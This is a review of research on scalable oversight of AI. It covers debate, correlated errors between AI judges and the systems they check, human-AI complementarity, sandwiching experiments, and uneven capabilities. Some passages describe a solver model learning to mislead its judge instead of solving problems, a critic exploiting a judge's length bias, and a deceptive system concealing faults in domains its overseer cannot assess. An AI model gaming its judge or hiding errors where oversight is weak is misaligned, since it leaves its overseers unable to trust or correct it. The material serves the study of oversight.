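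The largest recent gain came from AI agents doing the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered at best 23% of the gap on a task that involved predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%.

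The agents could submit any number of solutions and see the score each time, which made it easier to find a method that suited that particular test. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. A method that closes the gap between two small models may therefore do little for a larger pair.

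### Does debate help weaker judges?

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters had a text that the judges could not see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that without such hidden information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

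Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden. One AI model proposed an answer, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows the gain over a judge who heard only from the proposer, in points on a score that equally weights identifying correct and incorrect answers.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Gain from debate |
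|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 |

Debate helped at the two widest gaps and at the narrowest one, but not at the two in between, so the gap in problem-solving ability doesn't predict whether debate will help. Elasky and colleagues found that success instead required the critic to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge to check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. In the two pairs that did not benefit, judges checked less once a critic had spoken. This explanation rests on only five pairs and still needs testing on others.

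A wider gap can even make debate more useful, because a critic who is far better than the judge has more to offer. The gain is relative to a one-sided presentation, so the judge may still make many mistakes. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

Further rounds did matter when Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model. One copy of a Gemini model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, another argued that they were wrong, and a weaker model judged them. Without the critic, the solver learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the small gap between the other two methods. More importantly, accuracy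 stayed near its peak as training with the critic continued.

The researchers also widened the gap by preventing the judge from reasoning at length. The solver then learned to mislead the judge sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The critic could also exploit the judge, which favoured long arguments. With no length limit, the critic won almost every time, so the researchers had to impose one.

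The best oversight method may change as the capability gap grows. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The collaborative method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. However, the comparison used only one pair of advisers.

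Most of these experiments used AI judges, and people may respond differently. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI expert argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one, accuracy did not improve.

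The results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People had more room to improve than GPT-5.2 because many started with a false belief about the topic, but Gemma also had plenty of room and got worse.

Combining several people's judgements improved accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them.

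## Can an overseer with different strengths catch a stronger system's errors?

An overseer that makes more mistakes than a system can still catch some of the system's mistakes, as long as it is right on some of the questions the system gets wrong. Its value therefore depends on how many errors each makes and how many they share, because the overseer can't catch a mistake it also makes.

### How much can a less accurate checker add?

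Suppose a system and a checker answer the same yes-or-no questions. The system is wrong on a share p₁ of them and the checker on a share p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ. The share on which both are wrong is

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply this standard formula to AI overseers in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If the overseer and the system each err on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

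| System wrong | Checker wrong | Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of the system's errors the checker exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 5% | 20% | 0 | 1% | 80% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.8 | 4.1% | 19% |

If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a checker that is wrong 20% of the time will catch 80% of the system's errors, provided the two make errors independently. A checker that is wrong only 5% of the time will catch just 19% of them if its errors are highly correlated with the system's.

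The less accurate checker also raises many false alarms. It disputes 23% of the system's answers, and only about 17% of the disputed answers are wrong, so someone still has to settle each disagreement. But the objections narrow the search for errors, because the error rate is 5% across all answers and 1.3% among those the checker accepts.

An independent checker is useful only if it objects more often when the system is wrong than when it is right. Objecting at the flip of a coin is independent of the system and would flag half of its errors, but it would also flag half of its correct answers, so it adds no information.

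### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The most detailed study of this question is *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025). Its measure of similarity, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

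CAPA measures how much two models agree beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. Each model assigns a probability to every option in a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose there are four options and each model gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 on average. Independent models would then agree 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of the time. If observed agreement is 76%, it exceeds chance by 24 points out of a possible 48, so CAPA is 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance. An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, but CAPA doesn't count different wrong answers as agreement.

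Goel and colleagues first tested whether AI judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

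A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it believes, so it accepts a wrong answer that matches its own, even if it has no preference for models like itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show this effect by using one model's answers to mark another's. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A weaker overseer will therefore miss the errors it shares with a stronger system and also reject correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

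Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues tested weak-to-strong generalisation by training stronger models on weaker models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two models made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

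On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and reached 82.5% after learning from supervisors that were 79.2% accurate. Training on correct labels instead brought them to 86.3%, which researchers had treated as the ceiling. If a student could also answer every question that only its supervisor got right, it would reach 89.2%. The students picked up some of this complementary knowledge. Where the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of that is probably luck, because two training runs of the same model can give different answers to hard questions.

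The last result, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, is the most worrying for oversight. Goel and colleagues found this by dividing 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those from other developers in its group. Kim and colleagues found the same in over 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but accurate models shared errors even when they came from different companies.

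Adding more AI judges doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges' errors correlate at φ on average, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, against 71.8% for the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten other judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

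Kohli's figure for human judges was much higher, at 5.8. But the comparison probably favors people, because the test's correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and the models may share a reading of ambiguous sentences that differs from the usual human one.

Majority voting also makes poor use of a few differences between judges, because it discards any objection that only one judge raises. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) pooled all the problems that any of several AI reviewers found in research papers with inserted errors. Together the reviewers caught 83.3% of the errors, while the best single model caught 71.6%. Pooling works best when people can easily confirm each objection, since it also collects every reviewer's false alarms.

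### Does the checker have to be stronger?

In March 2026, Gorbett and Jana tested whether a checker needs to be more capable than the system it checks. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, one model answers a question and a second model reads the answer without writing anything. The answer's score, called perplexity, is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the second model assigns to its tokens (words or parts of words). A high score suggests an error. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 10.

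The measure of success was the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's perplexity reached 0.73 on average, compared with 0.60 for the first model's own uncertainty. Models are sometimes confident in wrong answers, and a second model that doesn't make the same mistake can reveal this.

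Whether a stronger checker helped depended on the task:

| Task | Correlation between accuracy gap and success at detecting errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.22 | 0.43 |

On MMLU, checkers the same size as the system but from another model family matched much stronger checkers. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models with different training make different confident mistakes on these questions. In trivia, however, the checker has to know a fact that the system doesn't, and a model of similar size often has the same gaps in its knowledge.

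The MMLU result is weaker evidence for weak overseers than it seems. With at most 15 pairs of models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. Models of the same size also weren't always equally good. In the most successful of these pairs, the system answered 56% of the questions correctly and the checker 72%. The checker was at least as accurate as the system in every pair, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show what happens when a weak model checks a strong one.

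Solving a problem independently is sometimes a better check than reading the answer. On the mathematics problems, perplexity achieved only 0.62. When the checker instead solved the problem itself and the researchers compared the two answers, success rose to 0.90. Perplexity takes less work but misses many errors that an independent attempt would reveal. However, an overseer can only make such an attempt on problems within its ability.

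### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Developers most need to know how many errors two models share on questions whose answers nobody knows. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana found a way to count some of these shared errors. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one must be true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The fraction of pairs where this happens is a minimum for how often the two models accept the same false claim.

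Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in ten of the pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, and the method certifies these six errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim. If both do, their answers are consistent, and without an answer key we can't distinguish them from agreement on the true claim.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with up to 405 billion parameters. Across four sets of claims, the certified minimum was reliably above zero in 341 of 379 comparisons between two models' answers. Some models tended to accept every claim, which inflated the minimum. After a correction for this, on three of the sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair jointly accepted were false, but the method could certify only 2% to 11%. A low minimum therefore doesn't prove safety, and training models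 to be consistent would lower it without necessarily removing any shared errors.

The study also gives a reason to consider accuracy as well as difference. Besides the models' answers, the researchers tested simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Using the classifiers instead reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. Disagreement between two classifiers exposed only about two-fifths of the better one's mistakes.

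Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. About half of these shared errors would occur even if the classifiers erred independently, because each was wrong fairly often. A developer who chooses an overseer from another company therefore gains less than one might expect, and would do better to measure both accuracy and shared errors.

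### Do people catch what AI misses?

People and language models learn very differently, so people might be the best source of errors that differ from a model's. But early evidence was discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

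The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. One research team used the same experimental design for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

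Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision and could replace the AI's right answers with wrong ones. The losses show that this arrangement worked badly, but the people may still have known something useful.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same three researchers in October 2026, uses AI agents to find and combine studies of generative AI. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. They did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task.

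A weaker partner can help a stronger one. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered questions alone and then with an AI model. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39% right alone, less than the average person, but people did significantly better with it than without it. People working with AI also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

The most favorable result for oversight comes from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people and an AI checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the people's majority vote on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose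 the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

Two later studies failed to repeat this success on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining the two raised accuracy by 0.4 points. On tests of spotting deception, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so it could not be used to decide when to ask a person. The participants were not experts, and experts might have added more.

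*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares people with AI models on tasks relevant to AI safety, such as recognising unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which of the two answers to pick would be right on 78.0%. People's errors correlated less with the AI models' errors (0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (0.60).

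These figures overstate what people know, because they include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would give the right answer on half of Sonnet's errors, or 17% of all items. Lucky guesses are rarer on some of the tasks, which had more than two possible answers. Random mistakes also lower the correlation between errors. Practical rules for choosing between the two answers provide a more informative test, and on average they did not beat the better source. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the rule that turned out best in each case averaged 0.3 points below the better source.

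Showing people the AI's answers can erase the differences that make people useful as overseers. People's accuracy on questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when Shi and colleagues gave them Sonnet's top three answers with reasons. The researchers caution that the comparison does not establish causation, but Jain and colleagues also found that people relied too much on an AI's verdicts and explanations. Showing only the search results and evidence the AI had found worked better, raising combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 review and found that AI explanations were associated with better combined results when people learned whether they had been right, and with worse results when they did not.

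All of these experiments had answer keys, but much real oversight requires noticing that something is missing or unjustified. People may have a larger advantage at this. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the files that tell AI coding agents how to behave. In 109 of the 139 cases where people and AI reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed. About a quarter of people's comments were about missing content, compared with 5% of the AI's. The AI's comments were more often about formatting.

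The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the same changes. Each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns the human reviewers had raised, and together they raised 6.9%. These results suggest that replacing human reviewers with AI would change which problems get noticed. A second human reviewer would probably miss many of the first one's concerns too, so the low overlap isn't entirely due to the reviewers being AI.

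### Will the differences last?

A system and its overseer may make more of the same errors as both improve. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors correlate at 0.3. Both are then wrong on 3.7% of questions, and the overseer exposes 63% of the system's errors. Developers later halve both error rates, but the correlation rises to 0.8. Both are now wrong on 4.1%, and the overseer exposes only 19% of the system's errors. Undetected errors have become slightly more common, but a developer who tracked only disagreements would think oversight had improved, because the two now rarely disagree.

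Nobody knows whether correlations will rise this much. Goel and colleagues did not establish what caused the trend they found, though similar training data and methods are a plausible cause. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate models would all appear to make the same mistakes. Hard questions could have a similar effect, although the researchers found only slightly more similarity on them. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models released by early 2025.

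Developers could deliberately try to keep overseers different from the systems they check. Changing the architecture may not be enough, since Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that even models with different architectures make similar mistakes. They call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without harming its abilities.

People won't necessarily converge with AI in this way, particularly if they form their own judgements before seeing its answers. But as the system improves, a smaller share of their objections will be right. If a person is wrong 20% of the time, independently of a system that is wrong 0.5% of the time, only about 2% of the person's objections will be right. The person still notices four-fifths of the system's errors, but someone has to investigate about 50 objections to find each error.

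## What happens when the overseer is weakest where the system is strongest?

An overseer's chance of catching a fault depends on its ability in the fault's domain. Engels and colleagues gave each model one general rating, but their Elo formula, which converts a rating gap into a chance of success, works equally well with a separate gap for each domain. Suppose an AI system does chemistry, law and accounting, and its ratings across the three average 200 points above its overseer's. If the gap is 200 points in every domain, the overseer succeeds 24% of the time in each. If the system is instead 600 points ahead in chemistry and level with the overseer in law and accounting, the overseer succeeds 3% of the time in chemistry and 50% of the time in the other two.

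| Situation | Gaps of 200, 200 and 200 | Gaps of 600, 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The domain is random | 24% | 34% |
| The overseer picks the domain | 24% | 50% |
| The system picks the domain | 24% | 3% |
| One success in three domains is enough | 56% | 76% |
| The overseer must succeed in all three | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Uneven abilities help an overseer who can choose where to check. An auditor who knows law better than chemistry, and suspects that the system invents evidence, could look for invented court cases instead of invented chemical data. But this works only if the system behaves similarly in both domains. If the system makes an honest mistake in the chemistry, checking court cases won't reveal it. In ordinary work, what needs checking depends on the task, and a chemical plant has to be safe even if nobody at the company can judge its design.

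A deceptive system would hide things in the chemistry. Faults can also become concentrated there without any deception, because repeated checking removes them everywhere else. Suppose each domain starts with 100 faults, and developers fix whatever the overseer catches in each round.

| Rounds of checking | Faults left with even gaps | Faults left with uneven gaps | Of these, in chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
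| 1 | 228 | 197 | 97 |
| 3 | 132 | 116 | 91 |
| 5 | 76 | 92 | 86 |

With uneven gaps, the overseer does better at first and worse by the fifth round, when 93% of the remaining faults are in chemistry. The calculation is optimistic because it gives the overseer a new 3% chance of catching each chemistry fault in every round, when someone who lacks the knowledge to see a fault will probably miss it again.

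### Supervising a system that knows more

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed a way to study such gaps while some people still know more than the AI. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less skilled group supervises the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a model, and doctors would judge the advice. Keeping the experts out until the end imitates a future in which no human expert is good enough to help.

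In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants could question a chatbot while answering two kinds of multiple-choice question. Some came from specialised exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants didn't have time to read within the five-minute limit, so the chatbot's advantage there was speed.

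| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Groups of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, individuals closed a little over half of the gap between their accuracy and the experts' on exam questions, and about 63% of it on stories. They did this partly by turning questions they couldn't answer into ones they could check. They asked for quotations and looked for them in the story, and they restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the model's answers were consistent. They learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

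These were favourable conditions. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not have. They also left out the best of the five participants on each task, because that person outperformed the model without help. This kept the model's ability between that of the unaided participants and that of experts, but the results come from only four people per task.

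Participants were also sometimes confident in wrong answers. On exam questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, its answers were right only 81% of the time. An overseer that sure has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

Later experiments are more realistic. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise guide a model as it writes the requirements for a program, and an expert evaluates the result. The non-experts are weak at judging software, but they know better than the model what they want the program to do, even if they can't fully put it into words. *Confirmation bias* (2025) builds on Bowman's experiment with two studies under more realistic assumptions, and identifies people's tendency to favour what they already believe as a challenge for such methods.

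Sandwiching stops working once a model surpasses every expert, because nobody can grade the result. Cotra hopes that methods that have worked in many fields, and for people at several skill levels, will keep working beyond that point. This is plausible for a model slightly better than the best experts, but success at small gaps is weak evidence about a gap of 600 points.

Specialists who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out one wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial judgements. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the system's answer is wrong, the specialist will rule it out a third of the time. If specialists rule out 10% of the system's answers, about 30% must be wrong. The estimate fails if specialists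 tend to recognise only the obvious mistakes, which a capable system rarely makes. The method also leaves two-thirds of the wrong answers unidentified.

### Paying for work you can't judge

A commenter on Cotra's proposal pointed out that people have faced this problem for centuries. A business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract knows what the contract should achieve, but not whether its wording will achieve it. The commenter doubted that anyone had found a good solution, and expected an owner who also knew the law to end up with a much better contract.

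Economists call such services credence goods. The buyer can't judge what service was needed, often even after receiving it. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel tested how sellers treat such buyers by sending one man, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. He had slight decay in the enamel of a tooth, which did not need a filling according to Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers.

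Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended unnecessary treatment, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named 13 different teeth.

Money seems to explain part of this. The chance of an unnecessary recommendation was more than one percentage point lower for each extra day that patients had to wait for an appointment, which suggests that dentists with free time were finding work to fill it. Dentists who displayed their prices were 16 points less likely to overtreat, according to The Journalist's Resource's *28% of Swiss dentists recommend unnecessary fillings*. But these are correlations, and the variety of teeth suggests that some dentists may have misread the X-ray, which the patient could not have distinguished from dishonesty.

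On some visits, the man hinted at a second opinion by mentioning that he had sent his X-ray to an online service and was curious to compare its diagnosis. This made no significant difference to how often dentists overtreated. Gottschalk and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Currie and colleagues in Chinese hospitals, where test patients complained of flu-like symptoms. When these patients signalled that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use, the share prescribed antibiotics fell from 64% to 39%. Knowing one relevant fact protected them, but that fact applies to most people with flu, whereas whether a tooth needs a filling depends on the individual tooth.

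The dental results are bad but not hopeless, since 72% of the dentists gave sound advice to someone who couldn't check it. Training, professional standards and personal honesty probably account for much of that, and an overseer can't assume that an AI system has equivalents. A patient who knew no dentistry could still have noticed, after collecting several of the bad estimates, that they named different teeth. Comparing AI systems' answers in this way is less informative when the systems make the same errors.

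### Do overseers know where a system is weak?

An overseer deciding where to check needs to know where the system is likely to fail. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything, so people generalise from what they have seen. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a student who uses AI to correct an essay's grammar and then trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city.

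This kind of generalising can make a better model less useful. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model is better, but a user who sees it solve hard calculus problems may assume that it can do all of mathematics. If that user gives it 100 questions of each of the three types, it gets 67% right. The first model's user asks it only arithmetic questions, and it gets 100% right.

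Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and revised their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions and used its predictions to measure how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight AI models.

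When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. The researchers then considered a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it is right. For this user, each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

The reversal is less striking than it sounds, because all eight scores were close. With such heavy weighting, the score mostly reflects how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. The figures imply that people would give either model's wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right, so they were overconfident about weak and strong models alike. The study also used models from 2024 or earlier, and let people see only one answer before judging.

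Economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphael Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI Performance* that people judge AI as they would judge a person. A person who fails an easy task will probably fail harder ones too, so people who see an AI fail at something easy expect it to do badly at anything harder. That inference can be badly wrong for an AI whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. For example, an overseer who sees a model misread a clock may underestimate its ability to find weaknesses in software.

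A later experiment suggests that such beliefs don't always change what people do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

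Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. However, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones did.

The small response to the number of errors may be the more important result for oversight. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, but bids dropped by only six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so low bids after one error may reflect doubts about themselves. Even so, their bids fell much less between one error and five than the apparent drop in earnings would justify.

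Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can rely on a tool very unlike a human if they know clearly what it can and can't do. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at language, but this causes no trouble because everyone knows it. On this view, the danger comes from not knowing a system's strengths and weaknesses, and unevenness matters because it makes them harder to learn.

Learning where a system is reliable can take a long time. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time on one kind of task, an overseer needs to see about 300 successes in a row. For a hundred unrelated kinds of task, that is 30,000 tests, and the overseer may have to start again with a new model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* also finds mathematically that this learning is slow when there are many kinds of task or when reliability varies sharply between them.

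The same theory predicts that users will run into a model's weaknesses more often than a simple average suggests. The model's reliable knowledge is like pylons along a road, with unsupported stretches between them. If one stretch is 1 km long and another is 9 km, the average length is 5 km. But a traveller at a random point is in the longer stretch 90% of the time, so the stretch they are in averages 8.2 km.

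Some failures don't follow a stable pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) examines whether models that fail at simple tasks lack the ability or use it inconsistently. An overseer can learn to avoid giving a model tasks it never gets right. But a model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at a task will pass three trials in a row 73% of the time and still fail one in ten later attempts.

Poor advice can also make people more confident. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. It also reviews evidence of the opposite error, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they have seen it outperform a human forecaster.

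### Are uneven systems safer?

An AI system with uneven abilities might be less dangerous because it needs people. Morris and colleagues argue that a specialist without broad competence may be unable to carry out complex plans across several domains, and so may be less likely to escape human control than an equally strong generalist. Planning a biological attack, for instance, takes both reasoning and subject knowledge. They therefore regard a rise in a system's lowest abilities as a warning sign.

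Suppose a plan needs five abilities, and the system's chance of success is 90% on four of them and 10% on the fifth. If the plan fails whenever one part fails, and the parts are independent, its overall chance of success is about 7%. The weak ability gives strong protection while it lasts, but raising the chance of success on that part to 90% would raise the plan's to 59%. A single improvement could therefore remove most of the protection.

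A person or another AI system could also supply an ability that an AI system lacks. Uneven ability therefore protects less against people who misuse AI, since a criminal with ordinary common sense can make up for a model's lack of it. It protects best against a system acting alone, and only if the people that system depends on notice what they are helping it do.

Morris and colleagues also make the opposite case. People who see a system excel at one thing may overestimate its weakest abilities and trust it too much. A system with superhuman skill and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. A strength may also emerge before anyone has prepared for it. For example, a sudden improvement in finding software vulnerabilities could endanger power grids or banks while the system is still poor at much else.

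Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how unevenness relates to real risks. The two arguments concern different dangers, so both can be right. A weakness in long-term planning makes it harder for a system to take control, but it doesn't help anyone check the system's work in chemistry. Safety depends on which abilities are weak, and an overall jaggedness index can't show that.

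### When separate checks fail together

Institutions often oversee experts whose work they couldn't do themselves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses central banks as an example. Most legislators couldn't set interest rates, but they hold the bank accountable. The bank publishes its minutes, its leaders must justify their decisions at legislative hearings, and politicians can replace those leaders. If the minutes are unhelpful, the hearings and the power to replace leaders still work.

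Rost argues that these checks stop being independent when the capability gap becomes very large. An overseer who can't follow published reasoning or testimony can't use either one. Sanctions fail if the overseer can't tell when to impose them or if the system can evade them. If three checks each miss 30% of serious failures independently, 2.7% get past all three. But if all three depend on the same ability to evaluate the system's work, and the overseer lacks that ability in 30% of cases, 30% get through.

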